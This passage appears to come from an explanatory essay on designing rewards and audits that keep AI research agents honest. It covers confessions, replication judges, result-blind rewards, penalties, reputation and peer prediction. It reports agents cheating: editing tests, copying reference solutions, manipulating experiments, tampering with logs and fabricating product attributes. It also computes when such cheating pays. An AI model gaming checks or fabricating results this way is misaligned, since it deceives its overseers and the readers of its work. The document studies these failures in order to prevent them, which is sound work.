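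Barak and colleagues note that a model might confess honestly to everything the developers ask about and nothing else. They suggest also reading the model's written reasoning, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. In their early tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read this reasoning, though many of the tests measured whether the model had been influenced by a hint, not whether it had done anything wrong.

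### A confession for a research paper

For the red-card study, a judge could ask the agent for three lists after it finishes the paper and compare each list with the agent's files.

| What the agent must list | Question | What the judge compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | Which models did you fit, what did each one show, and why did you leave it out? | The log of every command |
| Untraced numbers | Which file and entry does each number in the paper come from, and which numbers can't you trace? | The results files |
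| Unfinished work | Which steps of the original plan did you skip, change or only partly complete? | A plan dated before the first run, and the log |

The incentive to admit faults depends on the judge seeing the complete log. If the agent fitted twelve models and reported one, a judge who sees only the paper will accept almost any claim that there were no others. This is the well-hidden fault from the earlier table, where denial is rewarded most. A judge with the log can count the runs, so a false denial will usually fail.

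The agent must not be able to edit that log. Ghosh stored a signed record of every action outside the agent's reach. In a scripted demonstration, the agent's own copy was rewritten to hide two actions from a simple program standing in for a judge, but the signed record still contained both. Sonnet 5.5 never altered its copy in 40 trial runs, but a reward that depended on the log would give an agent more reason to try.

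Even with a complete log, the confession saves the judge from searching thousands of lines, and it can explain why the agent dropped a run. That explanation is the hardest part to verify. The judge can check "the model failed to converge" against an error message in the log, but "the specification was less appropriate" may be a sound judgement or an excuse for dropping an unwelcome result. The judge can at least require the agent to report the dropped estimate, so readers can see whether it would have changed the conclusion.

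Agents will still make sincere mistakes. An agent that took a number from the wrong run will name the wrong file in good faith, so the judge has to check that the entry matches what the paper says about it. An agent can also mistake a partial check for a complete one, as Claude Fable 5 did when it compared its finished runs with its schedule instead of its plan, so the form should make the agent go through the original plan item by item.

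A long confession can hide a serious fault among thirty trivial ones. If each accepted item earns the same reward, the agent gains as much from admitting to a rounded figure as from admitting that eleven models showed no effect. Ranking the admissions by how much they could change the conclusion, and giving most of the reward for the top few, would reduce the incentive to pad the confession.

Separating the rewards in training doesn't control how people use the confessions. Readers need confessions to disclose discarded runs, but a journal may reject a paper because of them. If users generate twenty papers and keep the one with the shortest confession, they favour agents that leave faults out as well as agents that do careful work. Checking each confession against its log before choosing would remove much of the advantage of leaving faults out, but only for faults that the log records.

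## Rewarding work that can be re-run, whatever the result

An agent's log records what it ran, so a judge that also has the code and data can rerun the work and check whether the numbers match. Developers can use this check to reward agents for reproducing published results, or for carrying out a plan that the judge approved before anyone knew the result.

### Reproducing a figure the agent hasn't seen

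In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe Faraday, an agent that learned by reproducing published figures. They work at Inherent, which developed Faraday, and all the results are their own.

Their task set, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure and its caption removed. It has an hour to write the code, run the experiment and draw the figure, using a seventh of a high-end graphics processor. If the original experiment is too large for these limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can and explain what it changed. It may use the internet, but not to download the paper or find code based on it.

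The original figure is only a partial answer key. A smaller experiment won't give the same numbers, and an agent could draw a matching picture without running anything. Falck and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for each task, with scores from 0 to 1 on five points:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original;
- how well it supports the paper's claim;
- whether the experiment does what the paper describes;
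- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing power;
- whether it followed the rules and didn't cheat.

The reward is the average of the five. Claude wrote the rubrics without seeing the original figures, so that the rubrics would test the claims and not details like axis ranges. Faraday never saw the rubrics, which made them harder to game.

GPT-5.5 applies the rubric. It has ten minutes to examine the original figure and the agent's code, saved file versions and full transcript, and it can rerun the code.

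Faraday started as the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. It plans the research and delegates the programming to a larger model, GPT-5.5 in the final version. During training, Faraday made eight attempts at each task. In the later stages, the judge also estimated how much each step had contributed to the score. When Falck and colleagues removed these estimates, training collapsed after about 50 rounds, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a single score for an hour's work which decisions were good.

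On the 242 machine-learning tasks, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent. But it had trained on those tasks, so the 68 held-out tasks from scientific applications are a fairer test. There it beat both models on 60 per cent of tasks, with an average improvement of 6 per cent over Claude and 8 per cent over GPT-5.5. Before training, the same small model with the same tools scored lower than every other agent. Training with this reward therefore changed its behaviour a great deal, at least by this judge's scores.

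On the training tasks, Faraday's advantage came from more thorough experiments, better support for its claims and figures that looked more like the paper's. It only matched Claude on integrity and on following the paper's method. GPT-5.5 judged the results, competed against Faraday and wrote Faraday's code. If GPT-5.5 scores its own code more highly, that could explain some of Faraday's lead over Claude, but not Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 working alone.

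### How well the judge agrees with people

The evidence is mixed for Falck and colleagues' claim that their judge agrees with human assessment. In one study, 19 people with or working towards a PhD ranked six attempts at each of ten tasks. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

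| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric judge, twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| A judge with one general prompt, twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The rubric judge and people | 0.19 | 60% |
| The general judge and people | 0.15 | 58% |

The researchers chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed, so the judges may agree with people more often on ordinary tasks. When the judges ranked a pair differently, people sided with the rubric judge 63 per cent of the time, which is not significantly more than half (p = 0.109). The rubric's clearest benefit is consistency, which makes training more stable but also makes the judge's mistakes easier to exploit.

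A second study used only cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 points above both rivals. People ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 comparisons, when chance would give about 14. People usually agreed with the judge when it gave Faraday a large lead, but the study doesn't show that they prefer Faraday on average.

### Shortcuts in the experiments

Falck and colleagues do not report a systematic search for exploits in Faraday's work. They read the runs in which Faraday beat its rivals by the most, and found shortcuts in the rivals' work. One figure showed that a neural network could learn to produce a precisely timed signal. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to make the training work. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered its network towards the desired signal with a special starting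 point and extra training objectives, then picked a version that showed the expected result.

In another case, Claude had to test whether skills an agent learned while exploring a game would help it with new tasks. Claude gave the agent a ready-made library that included skills for solving those tasks, so the experiment did not test learning.

These examples show that the judge can catch subtle shortcuts when it has the code, but not how often Faraday takes them, because the researchers chose cases where Faraday had done best. A random sample of runs from all three agents would allow a fair comparison. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole run afterwards gives an agent a less fixed target than a test written in advance, but they say it is not yet known whether this reduces reward hacking at scale.

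### When the published figure is wrong

A reward for matching published figures gives too little credit to an agent that honestly fails to reproduce an incorrect figure. The example rubrics that Falck and colleagues print reduce this problem. One allows full marks for the claim if the agent reproduces most of it and clearly says which part failed. Another allows full marks if the results differ because the experiment was smaller, as long as the agent says so. But none covers an agent that contradicts the paper because the paper is wrong, and the second gives such an agent an incentive to blame the size of its experiment.

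An agent that runs a sound experiment to reproduce a wrong figure might get full marks for method, effort and integrity, but half marks for resemblance to the figure and support for the claim, for an overall score of 0.8. An agent that manipulates the experiment to match the figure might get 1.0 if the judge misses the manipulation and 0.2 if the judge catches it. Manipulation has the higher expected reward if the judge catches it less than a quarter of the time. If the honest agent gets no marks for resemblance or support for the claim, its score falls to 0.6, and manipulation has the higher expected reward unless the judge catches it at least half the time.

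Training compares attempts at the same task, so eight honest failures with similar scores would do little harm. But if the agent manipulated the result in one of eight attempts and escaped detection, training would reinforce the manipulation.

Some evidence suggests that the judge penalises manipulation. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read GPT-5.5's runs and the judge's comments, then improve GPT-5.5's instructions. In the new instructions, Opus warned against cropping a graph to its favourable part and against stopping a run when it shows the expected trend, and wrote, "An honest miss scores far better than a manufactured match." This is one model's interpretation of the feedback, and it can only reflect manipulation that the judge noticed.

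Falck and colleagues acknowledge the objection but don't solve it. They mostly avoided the problem by choosing well-regarded, highly cited papers. They estimate that three large machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year. But expanding the task set would require judges that recognise results that don't replicate, and agents that test such results thoroughly and report them honestly.

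Giving full marks for every reported failure would also reward inadequate experiments. Faraday failed to reproduce several results that Falck and colleagues are confident are right. Suppose 10 per cent of figures are wrong, and an honest agent fails to reproduce 95 per cent of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the right ones. Only about 26 per cent of its failures would then involve a wrong figure, so most of the reward for failures would go to inadequate experiments.

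Figures that the developers know to be false would help. Falck and colleagues already have some. They had Claude rewrite ten papers to make a different claim about the same experiment, usually the reverse of the original. For example, the original paper on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, found that omitting a correction could make training unstable. The rewritten paper claims that the correction is unnecessary. If the originals were right, an honest agent should contradict most of the rewritten papers.

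Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 rewritten tasks, including ten where only the dataset was changed. But Falck and colleagues don't report how often each agent's results agreed with a reversed claim, which would help show whether the reward favours honesty. They also didn't compare the judge's assessments with people's on these tasks.

Developers could mix false figures into training and reward agents for reporting that these figures don't replicate. If the judge never caught manipulation, an agent that forced every figure to match would earn 1 point on each true figure and nothing on each false one. The honest agent from the earlier example would earn an average of 0.7 points on true figures and 0.95 on false ones. The honest agent would earn more on average only if more than 24 per cent of the figures were false. If the judge caught some of the manipulation, a smaller share of false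 figures would be enough.

### The society of 936 agents

Most new research has no published figure to compare it with, but a judge can still re-run it. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints. People chose the broad themes and set the budgets, and each agent typically led one study from literature review to publication. The results so far come from press accounts of a preprint that no journal has reviewed.

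When evaluation relied on the manuscript alone, agents often overstated null findings, pursued narrow variations of existing benchmarks and overlooked errors in their code, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers also examined the code and re-ran experiments on the original data, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). This exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text.

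Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on another press account, reports that when important review comments were checked by re-running the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already attracted serious comments, so the rate among all 936 papers is probably lower.

Two AI judges also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar preprints by people, without knowing which were which.

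| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high score for matching claims to evidence is hard to reconcile with so many reversed conclusions. If these judges saw only the text, cautious wording could have earned a high score even when the code was faulty.

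The press accounts don't mention whether papers were randomly assigned to the two kinds of review, so they don't show how much re-running the code improves review in general. They also don't mention any training on the reviewers' verdicts, so the study is evidence about what a judge can detect, but not about how agents would change if their reward depended on the judge's verdict.

### Approving a study before the results exist

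Re-running the code can confirm a reported number, but it doesn't show how many other analyses the agent tried. Nihar Shah's team wants research agents to log what they tried, what failed and what they reported, according to NDTV. Even with a log, an agent has a reason to search for a striking result if striking results earn more reward.

Registered reports remove much of the reason to prefer a positive result. In this format, introduced by the journal *Cortex* in 2013, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect the data. If reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the results, but they can't reject the paper because the result is null.

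Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared two kinds of psychology paper in *An Excess of Positive Results*, 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. Ninety-six per cent of the ordinary papers supported the first hypothesis they tested, as did 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Studies weren't assigned to a format at random, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses or to test earlier findings they doubt, and many of the 71 were replications. Still, 96 per cent is an implausibly high success rate for unselected studies. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, only about 80 per cent of results would be positive.

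*A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes a similar order of events for agents. Reviewers compare proposals and divide a limited computing budget among them before the work starts, while a person controls only the total. This rewards good plans, but an agent still has a reason to exaggerate its results if its later funding depends on how exciting they were.

### What a null result would earn

A result-blind reward for an agent could be s × c. Before the agent sees the data, the judge sets s by scoring the question and plan from 0 to 1. After the agent finishes, c is 1 if it carried out the plan, its code reproduces the reported numbers and its conclusion follows the plan. Otherwise, c is 0.

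For the red-card study, the plan would specify one statistical model, the smallest difference between the groups that matters, and how to interpret the confidence interval. If the whole interval is above that difference, the data support the hypothesis. If the whole interval is below it, the data rule out a difference that large. Otherwise, the study is inconclusive. If the plan is worth 0.6, the agent earns 0.6 in all three cases.

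Compare this with a reward of 1 for a significant result and 0.2 for a null one. Suppose the models are independent and there is no real difference, so each model has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive.

| Policy | Reward for significance | Result-blind reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the planned model and report it | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Fit twelve models and report the smallest p-value | 0.57 | 0.60 at most |

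Twelve models have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. In practice they would share the same data, which lowers that chance, but trying all twelve would still raise the first reward. Under the result-blind rule, trying them all earns the agent nothing extra, and the agent loses the whole reward if the judge notices that it departed from the plan.

The agent must write its plan before it sees the data. A journal can't easily tell whether a researcher has already looked at the data, but a developer can withhold the data until the judge approves the plan. This wouldn't be enough for the red-card data, because the published finding may be in the agent's training data. The developer would need new data, or a copy with a planted effect whose size the agent doesn't know.

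### What this reward leaves out

A result-blind reward is the same for a null result caused by a bug as for one from a sound experiment. This could make agents careless, because they no longer need the experiment to work. Registered reports address this with checks that don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. The red-card plan could require the agent to add a known difference to a copy of the data and show that its analysis detects it. If the analysis missed the difference, c would be 0. Requiring enough data would also help with overstated null findings, since a small study can miss a real effect.

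Unexpected findings earn no reward, so if the agent notices that the difference appears in only one country's league, it has no incentive to report this. Journals allow unplanned analyses in registered reports if they are clearly labelled. A developer could give a bonus for an unplanned finding once a new study, with its own plan and fresh data, has confirmed it. Rewarding the finding immediately would bring back the incentive to search for striking results.

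The rule also rewards originality only through s, and judges can't easily predict which questions will matter. Times Higher Education reports that 89 per cent of the human preprints introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. An agent that earns its reward by finishing approved plans may favour safe variations on familiar work even more. It may also learn to write plans that impress the judge, so the rule risks rewarding polished proposals instead of polished papers.

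Finally, someone has to check that agents carried out their plans. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that within weeks produced more work than the researchers could review. It estimates that a full review would take months, so a judge may be able to check only a sample.

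## Occasional audits and lasting penalties

A judge that checks only a sample of an agent's reports will miss most fabrications, so each one it catches has to cost the agent enough to make up for the rest. Suppose fabricating a result gains the agent g, and the judge catches it with probability d. If the judge catches it, the agent forfeits the gain and loses a further F. Fabrication then earns (1 − d)g − dF on average, so it stops paying when

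F > g(1 − d)/d.

At a detection rate of 50 per cent, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. At 10 per cent it has to exceed nine times the gain, and at 1 per cent, 99 times. A judge that audits a fifth of reports and spots half of the fabrications in them has a detection rate of 10 per cent.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for language-model agents and includes the effort of producing each kind of report. (The published inequality swaps the two effort terms, but the correct version follows from the paper's payoffs.) Fabricating a result saves the work of getting a real one, and the agent keeps that saving even when the judge catches the fabrication. If the saving is worth half the gain, the penalty at a 10 per cent detection rate has to exceed 14 times the gain instead of nine.

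Economists worked out this arithmetic for crime. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) credits Jeremy Bentham with the basic formula, a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. In 1968 Gary Becker added that inspections cost money while fines only transfer it, so the cheapest policy is the largest possible fine and few inspections. For research agents, false accusations and the way models learn create problems with this policy, even though enormous penalties seem attractive when a penalty is only a number.

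### False accusations

A judge may flag an honest report because the log is hard to follow or the agent made an honest mistake. Polinsky and Shavell explain that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence by narrowing the gap between the penalties that honest and dishonest people expect. Mistaken convictions also discourage people from taking part at all.

Suppose an honest report earns 1 point and a successful fabrication earns 2. The judge catches 10 per cent of fabrications, and each one caught loses the extra point and incurs the penalty. An honest report that the judge wrongly flags also incurs the penalty.

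| Honest reports wrongly flagged | Penalty needed to deter fabrication | Average reward for honesty at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 11.25 | 0.78 |
| 4% | 15 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.10 |
| 6% | 22.5 | −0.35 |

If the judge wrongly flags more than about 5.3 per cent of honest reports, any penalty that deters fabrication makes honest reporting worth less than submitting nothing. Training could then teach the agent to submit nothing, much as harsh penalties for wrong answers taught some models to abstain on every question. Better detection helps far more than a larger penalty. If the judge caught half of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest reports, a penalty of just over 1 point would deter fabrication, and honest reporting would still earn 0.98.

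### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

By Becker's reasoning, a 2 per cent chance of losing 50 points should deter as well as a 20 per cent chance of losing 5. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about behaviour in a model where agents can earn a credential or fake it, but finds that some combinations of probability and penalty are better for welfare than others.

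Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the idea in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model, and treated the average score of two larger reward models as true quality. In an audit, this average replaced the small reward model's score. If the small reward model's score had been much too high, the trained model also received a penalty that grew with the excess. They held the product of the audit rate and the penalty size constant, then had two other language models compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training.

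| Audits | Fine multiplier | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| Random 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| Random 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random 5%, no fine | 0 | 68.0% |

Rare, severe audits were barely better than none. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a rare, very large penalty letting a few responses dominate a training update. Frequent, mild audits give a steadier signal.

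They also tried auditing only suspicious responses, those that the cheap reward model scored well above a second one. This worked no better per audit than choosing responses at random. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, which may mean the model was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random auditing could be due to chance.

The study's main outcome was overall quality, but another part changed only the reward model and so tests the reward's effect on honesty. Before reinforcement learning, the model invented details in answer to 83 per cent of questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary studies and laws. Training on a reward model that favoured confident specifics raised this to 97 per cent. A reward model that favoured displays of diligence lowered it to 17 per cent, but the model then left 67 per cent of ordinary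 factual questions unanswered. This is direct evidence that a reward can increase fabrication, which Naboulsi's comparison of released models couldn't provide.

Audits can also fail if the agent's report determines what the judge checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a rule that checks the factors a model claims were most important to its answer. A model that claims no factor was important avoids these checks. The proposed fix is a minimum audit rate that doesn't depend on the report. For the red-card study, the judge could check the headline estimate and a random sample of the rest of the log.

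### Merchants with a reputation to lose

Many rewards have a floor, so a judge can take away all of a report's marks but cannot deduct nine times that amount. A lasting penalty avoids this limit by lowering what the agent earns from later work.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated marketplace built from real product catalogues. Language models acted as merchants and wrote listings. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and buyers preferred listings with more desirable attributes. An added attribute counted as fabricated if it didn't appear in the product's full record. Merchants told to be honest still fabricated attributes at rates of 63 to 80 per cent under competitive pressure.

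The platform never sees the full record. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. The penalty rule, CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), works in four steps:

1. The platform measures the merchant's complaint rate, D.
2. It subtracts an allowance for mistaken complaints, τ. If nothing is left, there is no penalty.
3. It multiplies the excess by a base strength c, and by a factor that rises with the merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1.
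4. It lowers the merchant's reputation by the result, after adding a little for natural recovery. A merchant with a lower reputation reaches fewer buyers in the next round.

The penalty is therefore

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

In the experiments, τ was about 7.5 per cent and λ about 3.6. With these values, an honest merchant with a 5 per cent complaint rate loses nothing. For the same excess of complaints, a top-rated merchant loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. Yang and colleagues penalise trusted sellers more because buyers scrutinise them less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints.

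The allowance protects honest merchants from false accusations. They kept all their sales under CARP, but only 89 per cent without the allowance. Under the four other penalty rules in the comparison, they kept between 91 and 96 per cent.

CARP doesn't need to know the truth about individual products, but it relies on two assumptions. The platform can't observe how much less often people complain about trusted sellers, so the designer has to assume a value. The platform also uses the merchants with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints, which works only if enough merchants are nearly honest. If almost all of them fabricate, the allowance for mistaken complaints will be too generous.

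### Separating the penalty from the note

These merchants didn't learn through training, so a lower reputation could affect them only if they noticed it and worked out the cause. Yang and colleagues therefore added SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction), a short note that a program inserts into the merchant's prompt after its reputation falls. The note says that the merchant's latest change is hurting its reputation and sales, and that it should reverse the change. It doesn't mention honesty. In the version with memory, a note stays in the prompt after the first fall and warns the merchant not to bring the change back, even once its reputation has recovered.

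Four versions of the experiment separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the note. The neutral note is only a request for the merchant to review how it approached the listing, and it appears in the same rounds as the SPARC note.

| Arm | Reputation penalty | Note |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral |
| C | Yes | Neutral |
| D | Yes | SPARC |

The neutral note (A against B) and the penalty on its own (B against C) each made almost no difference. Only the full mechanism in arm D greatly reduced fabrication. Without memory, merchants went back to fabricating whenever their reputation recovered. With memory, the fabricated share of added attributes held steady at about 0.20 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.16 for Gemma-3-27B. Compared with arm B, the reductions were 0.57 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma, both open models, and 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

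Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest rather than obedience, but the design doesn't establish this because no arm gave merchants the SPARC note without a penalty. The note tells merchants what to do, and one that obeyed it would remove its latest claims whether or not its sales had fallen. A fifth arm, with the note at the same times but no penalty, would show how much the penalty contributes.

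Another comparison favours their interpretation. When the prompt in every round included an explanation that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, fabrication stayed near 0.5, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 under SPARC. But that explanation was a general rule, while the SPARC note identified a specific change and included an instruction to undo it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might connect a lost sale with a false claim without help.

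### From sales to research

Readers of a false result on red cards may never find out that it is false, whereas buyers of a jacket that isn't waterproof find out when it rains. If 5 per cent of sound papers and 7 per cent of fabricated ones attract a complaint, a rule that tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5 per cent penalises neither. Yang and colleagues likewise find that CARP breaks down when complaints about false claims become hard to tell from noise. Research judges can do better by auditing logs at random, because detection then doesn't depend on a reader noticing something wrong.

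Complaints about research may also be biased, because readers probably object more to findings they dislike. An honest agent working on a contested question could therefore exceed a complaint allowance based on less contested fields. If its reputation then fell, it would have a reason to report what readers want to hear.

A damaged reputation also works as a penalty only if its owner persists. A developer can replace a discredited agent with a new version, and a model rewarded separately for each report has no stake in later ones. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a similar case in which an employee can't afford the fine, and recommend imposing the unpaid part on the employer. For a research agent, the developer or the person who submits the paper would bear the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell also recommend a lower fine for offenders who report themselves, which supports rewarding admissions.

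### Scoring flagged attempts zero

Since August 2026, the Coding Agent Index benchmark has given a score of zero to attempts flagged for reward hacking, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. On Terminal-Bench, one of its component tests, offences include editing the tests, copying the reference solution and reproducing a graded value that the agent never computed. Looking for the solution online isn't an offence if the agent finds nothing and then solves the task itself. A language model audits the full record of every attempt that passes, rather than an occasional sample.

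In the deterrence formula, a score of zero takes away the agent's gain, but F is also zero. An agent that would otherwise fail therefore loses nothing by trying to cheat. If the judge catches 80 per cent of cheating and undetected cheating always passes, cheating has the higher expected score on every task the agent has less than a 20 per cent chance of solving honestly. This would be a serious flaw in a training reward. It matters less in a public ranking, because Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* also shows how often otherwise successful attempts scored zero for an integrity violation, which can damage the developer's reputation.

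If every offence gets the same zero, an agent that has already copied one value has nothing more to lose by copying the rest. Polinsky and Shavell describe the legal remedy, which is to make penalties rise with the harm.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* offers two protections against false accusations. Developers can challenge a finding, and the judge is to be open source so that they can run it on their own submissions first. Running the judge themselves also lets developers adjust an agent until it is no longer flagged, even if the agent still cheats.

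How an evaluator counts cheating can also change its estimate of what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

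| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure removes its benefit, but may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks. Punishing only the faults a judge detects can favour agents whose faults go undetected. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less overt misbehaviour.

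### Whether the agent believes the offer

A penalty or promise in a prompt has an effect only if the model believes it. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about people, who respond to the punishment they expect, not the actual one. If an agent thinks an announced 10 per cent detection rate has only a 50 per cent chance of being real, it will act as if the rate were 5 per cent. The penalty needed to deter it then rises from nine to 19 times the gain.

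Models have good reasons to doubt what developers tell them, according to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026). Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and a model often can't tell whether a message comes from its developer or an impostor. No law protects AI systems from fraud, and developers select the information that models learn from. A model that reads "an honest null result will earn full marks" could reasonably suspect a test.

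Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that a company reserve a pair of text markers, called honesty tags, and promise not to lie intentionally between them. Only designated staff could use the tags, and the company would filter them out of users' messages. It would teach its models what the tags mean, log every authorised use and publish a compliance report each quarter. Forethought's draft allows false statements between the tags only in pre-training text and in some safety tests of models that have learned not to trust the tags.

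Ordinary tests could still contain false statements outside the tags, so researchers could keep giving agents planted data or false figures to reproduce. But the company would not make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy. It would also keep the parameters of the models it deploys, and records of experiments that deceived them, so that it could later compensate any models that turn out to have been harmed. Forethought words this as a statement of intent rather than a firm commitment.

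The proposal is a rough research note for discussion, and no company has adopted it as policy. It doesn't fully solve the problem of trust, because a developer could fake the policy along with the evidence for it. Even if a model used an outside tool to check that a tag was genuine, the developer could forge the tool's reply. Forethought's partial answer is for a company to adopt a policy early and include records of how it applied the policy, including violations, in the training data of later models. A research judge could similarly publish its past audits and the rewards it gave for null results, which would give agents some evidence that it keeps its promises.

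## Peer prediction when no answer can be checked

Audits deter fabrication only if the judge can recognise a false claim. On some research questions no judge can do this, at least not in time to reward the agent. Peer prediction is a family of reward schemes for such questions. These schemes reward an agent for how well its report helps predict other agents' reports, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

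### Why paying for agreement fails

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed the method for people who rate products. In its example, half of all products are good and half are poor. A rater has a good experience with 85 per cent of good products and 45 per cent of poor ones. After a bad experience, she still thinks there is a 54 per cent chance that the next rater will have a good one. If she earned a point for matching the next rater's report, she would therefore report a good experience.

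Peer prediction instead treats her report as evidence about what another rater will report. A program uses these probabilities to turn her report into a forecast, and a proper scoring rule sets her payment according to the forecast's accuracy. The program forecasts a 54 per cent chance that the other rater will report a good experience if she reports a bad one, and a 71 per cent chance if she reports a good one. She actually believes the chance is 54 per cent, so honesty has the better expected score under the logarithmic rule, −0.69 compared with −0.75. She doesn't have to calculate any of this, but she has to trust the program and expect the other rater to be honest.

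### Will the finding replicate?

Suppose two research agents separately examine a finding and judge whether it will replicate. Both judge "yes" with a probability of 0.4 and both judge "no" with a probability of 0.4, while each of the two possible splits has a probability of 0.1. Each agent therefore judges "yes" half the time, and when it does, the other agrees with a probability of 0.8. The first agent's score is

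ln Pr(second report | first report) − ln Pr(second report).

This is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, if the reports match, and ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92, if they differ. If the second agent is honest, an agent that judged "yes" can expect

- 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.19 for saying "yes";
- 0.2 × 0.47 − 0.8 × 0.92 ≈ −0.64 for saying "no".

An agent that always answers "yes" earns 0 if the forecaster knows this, because its report then doesn't change the forecast.

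If both agents always swap the labels, saying "no" when they judge "yes" and the reverse, their reports still match 80 per cent of the time and each still earns 0.19. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) note in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* that no scheme can reward honesty more than relabelling if it has no information about the agents except their reports. This is a minor problem in practice because swapping takes as much work as honesty, and a few questions with known answers would expose it.

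A forecaster that doesn't adjust to the agents' habits is a more serious problem. If it keeps using the original probabilities, two agents that always say "yes" each get a reward of 0.47, more than twice what honesty would get them. Miller and colleagues' method has this weakness, and Schoenebeck and Yu cite an online experiment in which participants exploited it by coordinating on the report that paid the most.

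*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that doesn't need known probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. If 30 per cent of reviewers say a finding won't replicate, but the group predicted 15 per cent, that answer scores well even though most reviewers disagreed with it. The method assumes that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do, so each respondent expects their own view to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec's proof needs an unlimited number of respondents with similar beliefs, though later versions work with small groups. Researchers have applied the method to medical diagnoses, chess and political forecasts, according to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*.

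### Language models as source, target and expert

Qiu and colleagues adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's scheme to language models. Several participant models answer the same question. Each takes a turn as the source, whose answer is scored, and as the target, whose answer a separate model, the expert, tries to predict.

The expert first reads three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, which show it how the two tend to respond. It then reads the new question and the source's answer, and a program records the probability that it assigns to the target's actual answer. The program repeats this without showing the expert the source's answer. If A_s and A_t are the two answers and P_j is the probability from expert j, the source's total score is

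Σ_t Σ_j [ln P_j(A_t | A_s) − ln P_j(A_t)].

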